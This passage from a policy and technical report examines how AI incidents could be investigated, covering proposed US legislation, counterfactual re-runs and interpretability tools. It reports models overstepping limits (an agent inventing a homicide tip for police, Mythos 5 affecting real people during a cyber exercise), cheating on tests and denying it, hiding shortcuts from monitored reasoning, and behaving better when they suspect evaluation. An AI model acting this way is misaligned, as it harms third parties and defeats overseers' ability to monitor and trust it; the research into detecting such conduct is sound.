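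The bill gives much stronger powers to the outside organisations that would check developers' safety practices. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization". This verifier could see unredacted records, speak to staff and examine systems where "reasonably necessary" for its work. It would report at least every six months on any failure or weakness in the developer's handling of catastrophic risk. "Systems" could well include a model's weights, which would make the verifier the closest thing in the bill to an investigator with white-box access. But it would assess a company's safeguards in general, and the incident provisions do not require anyone to call it in after a failure.

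The bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for incident reporting, third-party auditing or transparency about catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes this limit and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Rep. Obernolte's office presents it as a uniform national standard that avoids a patchwork of state rules. One likely effect is that New York's regulator would lose its chance to require causal reports by regulation, while the federal under secretary could choose whether to require them.

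Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored the bill. It was introduced on 23 July and was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

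Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the commerce secretary, according to Rep. Moran's office (*Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*). Under the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Incident Reporting Act*), the secretary would decide by regulation which developers and models are covered. In the Senate, the Secure AI Development Act would set up a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents and require secure testing before deployment, according to Sen. Warner's office (2026). AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors.

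A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Liability could lead to an investigation of causes through the courts, but it also gives companies a reason to write down as little as possible.

The table compares the proposals on the points that matter most for finding a cause.

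| Proposal | What triggers an investigation | Who runs it | Evidence it can compel | Who sees the result | Evidence from inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Society database | Nothing automatic; companies may look into repeated incidents | The companies | None beyond the required reports | Government and participating companies | Not mentioned |
| Aspen framework for Utah | Direct harm from a generative AI system | State officials, developers and experts together | No stated legal power | The public, through a company pledge | Not mentioned |
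| CSET | A significant incident | An independent agency | Not specified | Developers, policymakers and the public | Not mentioned |
| GovAI | A sufficiently serious incident or near-miss | Independent investigators | Developers must preserve specified data; powers of access not specified | Lessons go to the whole industry | Not mentioned |
| FRONTIER Act | Nothing automatic; an incident triggers only a report | Nobody after an incident; licensed verifiers assess the largest developers | Verifiers can see necessary records, staff and systems | Verifiers report to the under secretary and the developer | Not mentioned, though "systems" may include weights |

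All of these proposals except the Future Society's database and the FRONTIER Act's incident reports call for some kind of causal account, but none calls for a mechanistic one.

### The industry's case for narrower duties

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) makes the most developed case against broad new mandates. The Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published the brief in May, two months before the Hugging Face breach became public. It would limit compulsory reporting to precisely defined events, with thresholds that developers help to draw up, and leave near-misses and other lesser events to voluntary sharing.

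The Forum gives two reasons for this. If the definition is too broad, officials will receive so many reports that they may overlook the serious ones. And if sharing a worrying observation with other companies can trigger a legal duty to report it, companies will share less. Both risks are real, but the events of 2026 mostly fell below the kind of threshold the Forum has in mind. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition of a critical safety incident. If lawmakers had followed the Forum's advice, outsiders would have had to rely almost entirely on what the companies chose to tell them about these events.

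The Forum therefore has to show that voluntary sharing works. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The brief says this has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no examples. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had already found the details of how the companies implement and use the agreement unclear. The agreement's categories also don't clearly cover failures that involve no attacker, such as a model inventing a police tip. Its examples of vulnerabilities are jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards), adversarial inputs and data poisoning, all of which involve an attacker.

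The Forum's warning about deadlines is more persuasive. The Forum argues in its brief that if a deadline assumes a company has already finished its root-cause analysis, the report will be premature and unreliable, or the burden unrealistic. This counts against requiring developers to report a cause within 72 hours, but not against requiring it in a later report, as the European Code does. The Forum treats root-cause analysis as part of incident response, which the developer leads with help from outside consultants where needed. It does not discuss an investigation that someone else controls.

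Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, raised a more general objection in Bloomberg Government's article. He said that sweeping disclosure mandates can burden companies and "ultimately not produce information that's all that useful", and preferred a focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. The incident reports that state law now requires somewhat support his objection, since other developers can learn very little from a date and a short description. But this can also be used to argue for fewer, more thorough reports.

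Thierer also warned that reporting could lead to lawsuits. Jeanmarie disagreed, saying that a company that reports incidents, learns from them and makes improvements has documented its own diligence. This is true if the report shows the company behaving well, but a causal report might find that managers had ignored a warning, which would help the people suing. Jeanmarie's answer fits a database of short notices better than it fits an investigation.

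### What researchers have not settled

Even a well-funded agency would run into technical and practical problems. Wei and Heim say that incident investigation and analysis "remain immature in AI", and Sidhu and colleagues list open problems that any compulsory scheme would face.

Researchers have not agreed on what separates a near-miss from an incident, or on whether repeated occurrences of one failure count as one incident or many. Both questions affect when an investigation should start. Depending on the answer, Claude's twenty incomplete visa applications could be a single minor event or a pattern worth investigating. A duty to investigate "sufficiently serious" incidents would also need a common severity scale, which AI still lacks. Mature high-risk industries monitor near-misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

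Sidhu and colleagues note that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, which affects what an investigator could conclude. One scheme for labelling technical causes marks each label as "known" or "potential", and a causal report could sensibly do the same. A law that required "the root cause" without allowing for degrees of confidence would encourage developers to present guesses as findings.

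The evidence may also be missing by the time anyone investigates. Sidhu and colleagues want developers and deployers to preserve both technical and organisational context. Technical context includes users' interactions with the system, agents' actions, and changes to their tasks or permissions. Organisational context includes design decisions, safeguards, and the channels through which staff approved choices or raised concerns. Preserving these records is difficult because agents' memory systems may not let an investigator trace what happened, and logs of users' conversations raise privacy concerns. The records would support a good causal report but not a mechanistic one, because they do not include the model's weights.

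## What counts as the cause of a model's action

The argument for requiring developers to investigate AI failures assumes that a proper investigation can find the causes. Whether this is true depends partly on what "cause" means, because a developer may be able to establish a cause in one sense but not in another.

A but-for cause is a condition without which the event would not have happened. Live internet access was a but-for cause of the false homicide tip in Philadelphia, since a model working on an offline copy of the page could not have reached the police. Many conditions pass this test, including some that nobody would suggest removing, such as the police department's online form.

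A contributing factor makes an event more likely or more harmful, although the event might have happened anyway. The missing rule about forms was probably a contributing factor, because Haiku 4.5 might have broken such a rule. A root cause is a but-for cause whose correction should also prevent similar incidents. Anthropic's practice of testing on live pages without a tool to block submissions is a good candidate. So is any general tendency of Haiku 4.5 to invent facts that a form requires, which would remain after Anthropic cut off its tests' internet access.

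The but-for test gives odd results when causes combine. If an agent has been both instructed and trained to submit every form, it may still submit a form after someone removes either the instruction or the trained habit. Neither condition then passes the test, although together they plainly explain the event. Conditions that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that changes which "had looked beneficial individually" may have contributed to the problem in combination (quoted in Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). A law that required developers to identify a single "root cause" would suit neither situation.

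### One event and a tendency

A language model produces text in small pieces. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Two runs of the same model with the same instructions can therefore diverge early and end very differently.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 43 times with Claude Mythos 5. In nine runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These results suggest that the model has a tendency to do this in roughly a fifth of runs, though nine out of 43 is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 11% to 35%. It is harder to explain why any one of the nine went wrong when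 34 others did not. Part of the answer is which pieces of text the software happened to pick, and there may be no further reason to find.

An investigator could try to replay the bad run exactly. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include the settings needed to do this, such as the random seed, which fixes the software's sequence of random picks. But Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) point out in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that a replay may also depend on the model version, the state of the agent's tools, the documents it retrieved and any updates since the run.

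Even a perfect replay would only reproduce the event, without showing what caused it. If the investigator then changed one instruction and the model behaved well, that specific change might have made the difference, or any trivial rewording might have changed the outcome. Distinguishing these possibilities takes many runs under each condition. Investigators can therefore study the cause of a tendency with ordinary experiments, but they can usually give only a probability for the cause of a single event.

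### Which factors to look for, and which records reveal them

Before running experiments, an investigator needs some hypotheses. Ezell and colleagues offer three classes of factor, adapted from methods that other industries use to study human error:

- **System factors** stay the same from one use of the agent to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every use) and the scaffolding (software that connects the model to its tools).
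- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular occasion, such as an ambiguous task, excessive permissions or a misleading web page.
- **Cognitive errors** are observable flaws in how the agent notices information, understands it, makes decisions or carries them out.

System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which are closest to the harm in the causal chain. Ezell and colleagues stress that "cognitive" describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

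In the Philadelphia case, the live page was a contextual factor, and whatever training made Haiku 4.5 ready to invent a witness was a system factor. The cognitive error is harder to classify. It was a failure of understanding if the model thought the page was a mock exercise, and a failure of decision otherwise.

Ezell and colleagues had the same difficulty with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant, that let attackers obtain confidential data. Public information showed that the safeguards around the model had failed and that an attacker could place malicious text where Copilot would read it. It did not show whether Copilot mistook this text for a user's request or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. They write that investigators would need the activity logs, the model's written reasoning and documentation of the safeguards to tell which happened.

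The framework proposed by Ezell and colleagues has three classes, none of them specifically for organisational influences or unsafe supervision. The four-level aviation scheme they cite as a model has a level for each. An investigator who followed the framework closely could trace a failure to a badly written prompt and never ask who had approved it.

Ezell and colleagues give a more complete list of records. Activity logs should cover the inputs and outputs of every component, not only the model. System documentation should include the exact version, what changed in each update, and how the developer trained the model. Tool records should show what the agent could do with the tools, how it got access, what errors occurred, and the tools' state before and after. Incident reports could contain redacted versions of these records, while developers and deployers keep the full records for investigators.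 For severe incidents, they would also consider giving investigators white-box access, for example at the developer's premises.

Developers may delete the records needed to investigate a failure before anyone looks for them. Ezell and colleagues found that Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. If a customer's agent had sent the Philadelphia tip, which went unnoticed for 72 days, the developer could have deleted its record under a 30-day limit before anyone looked for it. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases or helping with financial decisions.

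### What each level of access can tell apart

Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the problem as a forensic one, where findings must survive a challenge in court or before a regulator. Their taxonomy of root causes includes poisoned training data, hidden triggers in the model, malicious instructions in its input, corrupted documents in a store it searches, jailbreaks, drift in the model's behaviour, and a model compromised or substituted in the supply chain. They set these against a null hypothesis of "benign but harmful" behaviour, in which a model working as built causes harm without any attack.

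Most of the causes named in the taxonomy involve an attacker. The federal definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker directed, so little in the taxonomy applies to these incidents besides drift and the null hypothesis. "Benign but harmful" would be the right label for the Philadelphia tip, but it doesn't explain the tip. The taxonomy is more useful for first ruling out an attack, after which an investigator would do better with the three classes of factor.

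What an investigator can find also depends on their access to the system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun place grey-box access between white-box and black-box access. It covers the logs and the rest of the deployed system, but not the model's weights or training data.

| Access | Who typically has it | What it can establish | What it cannot reliably tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The developer | Links between the behaviour and particular training data or changes in the weights | A true cause and a mere association, because the methods are often approximate |
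| Grey-box | A business that deploys the model | Whether recorded inputs, documents or tools reproduce the failure | Different faults inside the model |
| Black-box | An outside regulator | That the harmful behaviour is systematic | A fault in the model and a fault in its inputs |

In one hypothetical case, a financial assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and the developer, the firm using the assistant and the regulator differ in what they can establish about the cause. The developer traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm finds that a suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the recorded policy checks ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence conclusion. The regulator can show that the assistant behaves harmfully but not why, and later learns that the developer has already updated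 the model.

These confidence levels are judgements about an invented case, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun say nobody has yet evaluated their procedure across real investigations. "High" may be too strong, since they also warn that internal methods yield indicators, not automatic proof of causation.

Their most practical proposal is "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record of the exact model version, settings and retrieved material that produced a behaviour. This would demand much less of a developer than opening up its weights. Without it, an outside investigator cannot be sure of testing the right model.

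### A counterfactual re-run, worked through

A counterfactual re-run can test a suspected cause without anyone looking inside the model. In an invented example, a developer learns that its agent has submitted a harmful form. The developer restores the same model version, builds an offline copy of the website and repeats the task 200 times. The agent submits the form in 24 runs, or 12%. The developer then adds an instruction not to submit forms, changes nothing else, and repeats the task another 200 times. This time the agent submits the form in 2 runs, or 1%.

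The rate has dropped by 11 percentage points. Some of that could be luck, so the developer calculates the standard error of the difference:

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 200 + 0.01 × 0.99 / 200) ≈ 0.024

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 4.7 points either way, so the 95% interval is about 6 to 16 points, well above zero. Because the two sets of runs differed only in the added sentence, the developer can conclude that the instructions mattered.

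A developer that repeats the task too few times may miss the behaviour. At a true rate of 12%, a developer that ran the task ten times would have a 28% chance of seeing no submissions, and might dismiss the original event as a fluke. If the behaviour occurred on average once in 10,000 runs, the developer would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

If the prohibition never causes a submission, it would have prevented about 22 of the 24 submissions. There is therefore a roughly 92% chance that its absence was a but-for cause of the original submission. The developer cannot tell whether the original submission was one of those that would have happened anyway.

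None of this explains why the agent had a tendency to submit the form. The original instructions did not tell it to, and in 176 of the 200 runs it didn't. Perhaps training had rewarded the agent for completing every form it found, or perhaps the agent took the website for an exercise. The prohibition could have reduced submissions from 24 to two in either case, because a prohibition can suppress a behaviour whatever its origin.

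To help separate them, the developer could do another set of runs in which it tells the agent that the website is live and has real readers, but forbids nothing. A large fall in submissions would suggest that the agent had misunderstood its situation, while no fall would suggest that the misunderstanding was not the problem. UK AISI used variations of this kind to investigate Mythos 5's behaviour. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) say in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that they would need detailed information about the model's training process to assess whether it explained an inconsistency they found.

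The developer also has not shown that the missing sentence was a root cause. The new rule covers only forms, so the same agent might still send an unwanted email or make an unwanted payment. The developer would have to repeat the experiment on related tasks to find out whether it had corrected a more general problem.

Developers may also find causes that aren't there. If a developer tries 20 different changes and none has any real effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The developer could then report the most convenient one. A law that accepted re-runs as evidence should make developers list in advance the changes they will test, and report every result.

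### Written reasoning as evidence

The chain of thought can sometimes be a shortcut to the cause of an action, because the model may have written down why it acted. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose plan to cheat on an evaluation was evident in its reasoning. When a model writes out a plan and then follows it, an investigator has good evidence that the action was not a slip. The absence of a written plan is much weaker evidence that the action was a slip, and training can weaken that evidence further.

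*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly extended a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61%. But features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, although it had grown.

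This was a small run that did not feed into any production model, so the numbers may not carry over to other models. The explanation is fairly secure, however, because the model's discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning. Google could make that comparison because it controlled the training, which an outside investigator would not. Under the pressure, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end of the run, so its chain of thought was less reliable but still of some use. A causal report that relies on written reasoning should at least disclose whether training ever penalised that reasoning.

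More capable models also have less need to write their reasoning down. UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best earlier model it tested could solve only problems that would take about six minutes, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Deciding whether to submit a form probably takes far less reasoning than solving such problems. In the same tests, recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI gave no figures for how often models leave such content out in ordinary use.

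OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links both abilities to normal progress in AI. Models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect proxies but expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had anticipated.

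Reasoning that does appear in the transcript can also mislead. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming that the real people it affected were simulated, on grounds that did not support the claim. Anyone who took this at face value would conclude that a misunderstanding caused the actions. The researchers think it more likely that the model used "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion that it may carry on shapes how it reads the evidence. If so, correcting the supposed misunderstanding might not change what the model does.

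Asking the model afterwards is no better, because its answers are only weak evidence of what led it to act. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models UK AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. UK AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. Järviniemi and colleagues found that most of the models they tested would say, when asked separately, that an action would harm real people, yet often took that action while working on the task.

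### When the model suspects a test

Investigators may therefore prefer to rely on re-runs, but a re-run is a test, and many recent models are good at recognising tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one set of checks before Mythos 5.2's release, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This does not show that the model acted on the possibility, but according to cheema, Anthropic's internal readings linked such awareness to a concrete choice more often in Mythos 5.2 than in three earlier models, where they did so in 32% to 36% of audit transcripts.

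In the invented form example, this could make the failure almost disappear from the re-runs. Suppose the agent submits the form in 12% of runs when it does not suspect a test but in only 1% when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of the re-runs, the overall rate is 0.04 × 12% + 0.96 × 1%, or about 1.4%. The developer would then expect about three submissions in 200 runs instead of 24. It would probably conclude that the original submission was a fluke, and it could hardly show that a prohibition helped, because there would be so few submissions to prevent.

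The error can also go the other way, because a model that concludes that nothing around it is real may act more recklessly than in ordinary use. Investigators therefore cannot adjust every result upwards. The condition they change may also affect whether the model suspects a test. Telling the model that a website is live and its readers are real, for example, might make it more suspicious. If submissions then fell, investigators would not know whether the model had understood the warning or recognised the experiment.

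These problems have already limited a real inquiry. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their re-runs of the Mythos 5 incident because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation for them to trust the results. They also think Opus 5.5, a newer Claude model, may have behaved better partly because it suspected that someone was evaluating its alignment. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about how far improved training explains the better behaviour of newer models, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagree even though the two teams worked closely together and shared their findings, so a legal duty to report causes should leave room for competent investigators to disagree.

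More realistic simulations would help, and UK AISI is working on them. Investigators can also compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it does not, but the two groups may differ in other ways, and a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Tools that read activations might detect some of that unmentioned suspicion. The difficulty is smaller when the original incident also happened during a test, as with the Philadelphia tip and the Hugging Face breach, because the re-runs then resemble it more closely. It is greatest for an incident in ordinary use, because the investigator has to recreate a situation that the model had good reason to treat as real.

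## What interpretability can establish about a failure

Re-runs can show that adding one sentence makes a failure rarer, but not what in the model produced the failure. In the invented form example, they did not establish whether the agent had taken the website for an exercise or had learned to complete every form it found. Interpretability tools might distinguish between these explanations, but some show only that the model had certain information, not that the information made it act.

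### The standard a finding should meet

A developer that names an internal state as the root cause of an incident should be able to show that:

1. the state was present in the model during the incident itself
2. changing the state changes how often the model behaves this way
3. the obvious rival explanations did worse in a fair test
4. the method finds the right cause in models where researchers have planted one

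Presence and effect both follow from the idea of a but-for cause. Operators rarely keep activations, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun note, so a developer can usually show presence only if it has saved the weights and the transcript. Rival explanations matter because an edit to a model's activations can do more than the investigator intended. If the agent stops submitting the harmful form after an edit, the edit may have corrected a misunderstanding, or it may have left the agent unable to fill in any form.

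Nobody knows the true cause of a real failure beforehand, so an investigator cannot use the incident to find out whether their tools work. Researchers instead test the tools with auditing games, which Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Would this change your answer?* Usually, researchers fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrow set of examples) so that it has a quirk it hides, and an auditor tries to discover the quirk. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an influential game of this kind in 2025. They planted a hidden objective for teams to find, so they knew whether a team's answer was right.

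### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that detects one chosen state. To build one for evaluation awareness, researchers collect activations from texts in which the model faces a test and texts in which it does not, and label them. They then fit a weight for each of the thousands of numbers in an activation. For a new activation h, the probe computes the score w·h + b, where w is the list of fitted weights and b is a constant. A high score means h resembles the activations from tests.

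An investigator can run a probe over every step of a transcript with little compute. If the score rises just before the agent submits the form, the developer can report that information associated with tests was present at that moment, but not that it affected the agent's decision. A model that reads a web page represents its language, topic, tone and much else, and most of this does not affect whether the model presses a button.

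A probe can also learn the wrong thing. If most of the tests in its training examples were short and most of the real tasks were long, it may detect length instead. Even an accurate probe raises many false alarms when the state is rare. Suppose it flags 95% of the steps where the state is present and 2% of the steps where it is absent, and the state is present in one step out of 200. In 10,000 steps it would flag about 48 correctly and 199 wrongly, so about four out of five flags would be wrong. An investigator who searches a long transcript for signs of deception will probably find some, and should disclose how many steps were searched and how many probes were used.

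### Sparse autoencoders and single neurons

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, from the activations themselves. It approximates each activation as a sum of a few features from the dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, a fixed pattern across the numbers in the activation, and each z is how strongly that feature is active. Most z values are zero. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. After an incident, a developer could report that a feature usually active on fictional scenarios was strongly active while the agent read the page.

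In 2025, OpenAI used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) outlines the method. The researchers compared the model before and after the problematic fine-tuning and selected the features whose activity differed most. They then sampled the model's answers while turning those features up or down, to see which features affected the misbehaviour. Several of the features that affected it resembled personas, or characters that a model can imitate, including a toxic one.

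This comes close to a root-cause analysis, because it connects a change in training to an internal feature and the feature to behaviour. But the researchers already knew which fine-tuning had caused the problem. A developer investigating a real incident may have dozens of training stages to examine, and may not have saved a copy of the model from before each one.

The usual mistake with SAEs is to assume that a feature does what its label suggests. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a simple test of this assumption on two small, old models. The experimenters took a sentence for which the model preferred one verb form and replaced the values of five features with those from a sentence that called for a different form. With a standard SAE, this never changed the preferred form in 512 tests on GPT-2 or 264 on Pythia-160M. Replacing five random features did no better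 on GPT-2. Two modified sets of features did better on that model, but changed the verb form in only about 9% and 7% of cases on average. Replacing more features at once might have worked, and newer models may differ. Still, a developer that had examined the features without editing them would not have known that these edits would leave the verb form unchanged.

Investigators can also study neurons, the model's basic computing units, without training a dictionary. Researchers had largely given up on neurons because many of them respond to several unrelated things, but that view is changing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons detect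 harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons have an advantage in forensic work because they are part of the model. An SAE only approximates the model's activations, so a finding about its features may partly reflect the SAE rather than the model.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph, a method Anthropic introduced in 2025, is an attempt to trace the whole path from a prompt to an output. Researchers replace parts of the model with a more readable stand-in made of features and run a single prompt through it. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next piece of text, then delete the small contributions to leave a diagram that a person can follow.

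Most experiments measure a tendency over many runs, but a graph covers a single text, possibly the one from the incident. A developer could use a graph to argue that the words "unsolved homicide" on a page activated features for witness statements, which raised the probability of an invented description. The graph would explain the probabilities, but not why the software happened to pick one piece of text over another.

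The main danger is that the stand-in reaches the same output as the model by a different route. Arora and colleagues trace circuits directly through the neurons instead of using a separate dictionary, which should reduce this problem. Their method does not solve the problem of scale, because a graph explains one small piece of text and an agent may produce many thousands before it does anything harmful. The investigator has to choose which piece to treat as the decision, and a different choice could lead to a different explanation. A graph is therefore a good source of hypotheses, which the investigator still has to test by changing something.

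### Steering and ablation

Researchers can change a model's activations while it runs. In steering, they add a direction v to an activation h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. In ablation, they remove the part of h along v. They then repeat the task and compare how often the behaviour occurs with and without the edit. Unlike tools that only read activations, this directly tests whether an internal state affects the behaviour.

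*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes an example from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with evaluation awareness and repeated the tests, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. A probe could have shown that the model recognised the tests, but the researchers needed an edit to show that this recognition was probably hiding misbehaviour. The same technique could help with re-runs of an incident, although it only partly solved the problem here.

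A direction rarely represents only one idea. The direction for "this is a test" might also represent caution or politeness, and a strong edit can push the model into a state it never enters in normal use. Investigators therefore need controls. In the form example, suppose that ablating a direction for "this website is an exercise" reduces submissions from 24 to 6 in 200 runs. If ablating random directions of the same size leaves about 24, and the agent still fills in harmless forms correctly, the developer has good evidence that this direction affects submissions. If the random ablations also reduce submissions to about 8, the developer mostly has evidence that damaging the agent in general reduces submissions.

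An edit that doesn't change the model's behavior can also mislead. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, because the model recalls the fact through several paths. If the developer switches off one neuron and the agent still submits the form, the concept that neuron represents may still be part of the cause.

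### Putting activations into words

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are the most important addition to these tools since 2025. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a written description. The other, the reconstructor, produces an activation from that description alone. Training both copies to make this activation match the original more closely requires no labelled examples. An investigator picks a point in the transcript and reads the verbaliser's description of the activation there.

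Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for three Claude models, including Haiku 4.5. Anthropic therefore had a tool for describing Haiku 4.5's activations in May 2026, two months before the model sent the false tip in Philadelphia. In Anthropic's pre-release audit of another model, Claude Opus 4.6, NLAs revealed evaluation awareness that the model had not stated. The researchers wisely checked such findings with other methods, since NLA training does not explicitly reward true descriptions.

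*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) attributes this gap to the training objective, regardless of the model or its size. The reconstruction test checks only whether a description contains enough information to regenerate the activation. A description could get the gist right, such as that the model is filling in an official form, but include a false detail about what the model predicts will happen next. It would still score well if that detail hardly affected the reconstruction, even though the detail might be what readers of an incident report care about.

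In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested NLAs on questions with known answers, using the small open model Qwen3-8B. One test examined knowledge that the model had but could not report. They asked the model to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer, using 32 different wordings. For almost every wording, the model did better when it read NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text. This is good evidence that NLAs can reveal information that questioning would miss. The advantage should shrink for stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone.

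Another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests resembles the Philadelphia case. They gave the model clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it made up a result without admitting it. A judge then looked in the descriptions for signs that the model knew the result was false, such as the phrase "mock license records". Such signs appeared, but scores varied so much between training runs that they did not use the test to compare versions of the NLA. A developer that relied on one trained NLA might get a different answer from another.

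Their test of causes was harder. The model saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When it got the last question wrong, the experimenters removed the misleading mark to see whether its answer changed. A judge had to infer from an NLA description whether the mark had influenced the model. Scores rose early in training but then stopped improving, even with better NLA designs. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, re-running the model would still be necessary even with better methods of reading activations.

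A short final phase of training that rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones could reduce false claims. But applying this pressure throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged. Longer ordinary training also made NLAs worse at some tasks, even as the reconstructions kept improving. The reconstruction score is therefore a poor guide to whether an investigator should trust a description.

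*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a description can correctly identify what an activation represents without explaining why the model acted. Probes have the same limitation, since they can show that information is present in a model but not that it affected the model's behavior. This limitation is easier to overlook when the tool produces fluent English.

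### Tracing behaviour back to training data

Training-data attribution tries to identify which examples made the model behave as it does. A common approach estimates, without retraining the model, how the probability of an output would change if a particular training example had counted for slightly less. The investigator repeats this for many examples and ranks them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list it among the techniques available with white-box access, along with comparing the weights before and after a training stage.

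This would be the most useful kind of finding for the Philadelphia tip, because Anthropic was already changing its training. A developer could report that a batch of exercises that rewarded plausible answers in every field of a form ranked highest. But the ranking might favour documents that merely look like the output, such as real witness statements, over the exercises that taught the model to invent things. The estimates are also approximate, and a general tendency may come from small contributions by millions of examples.

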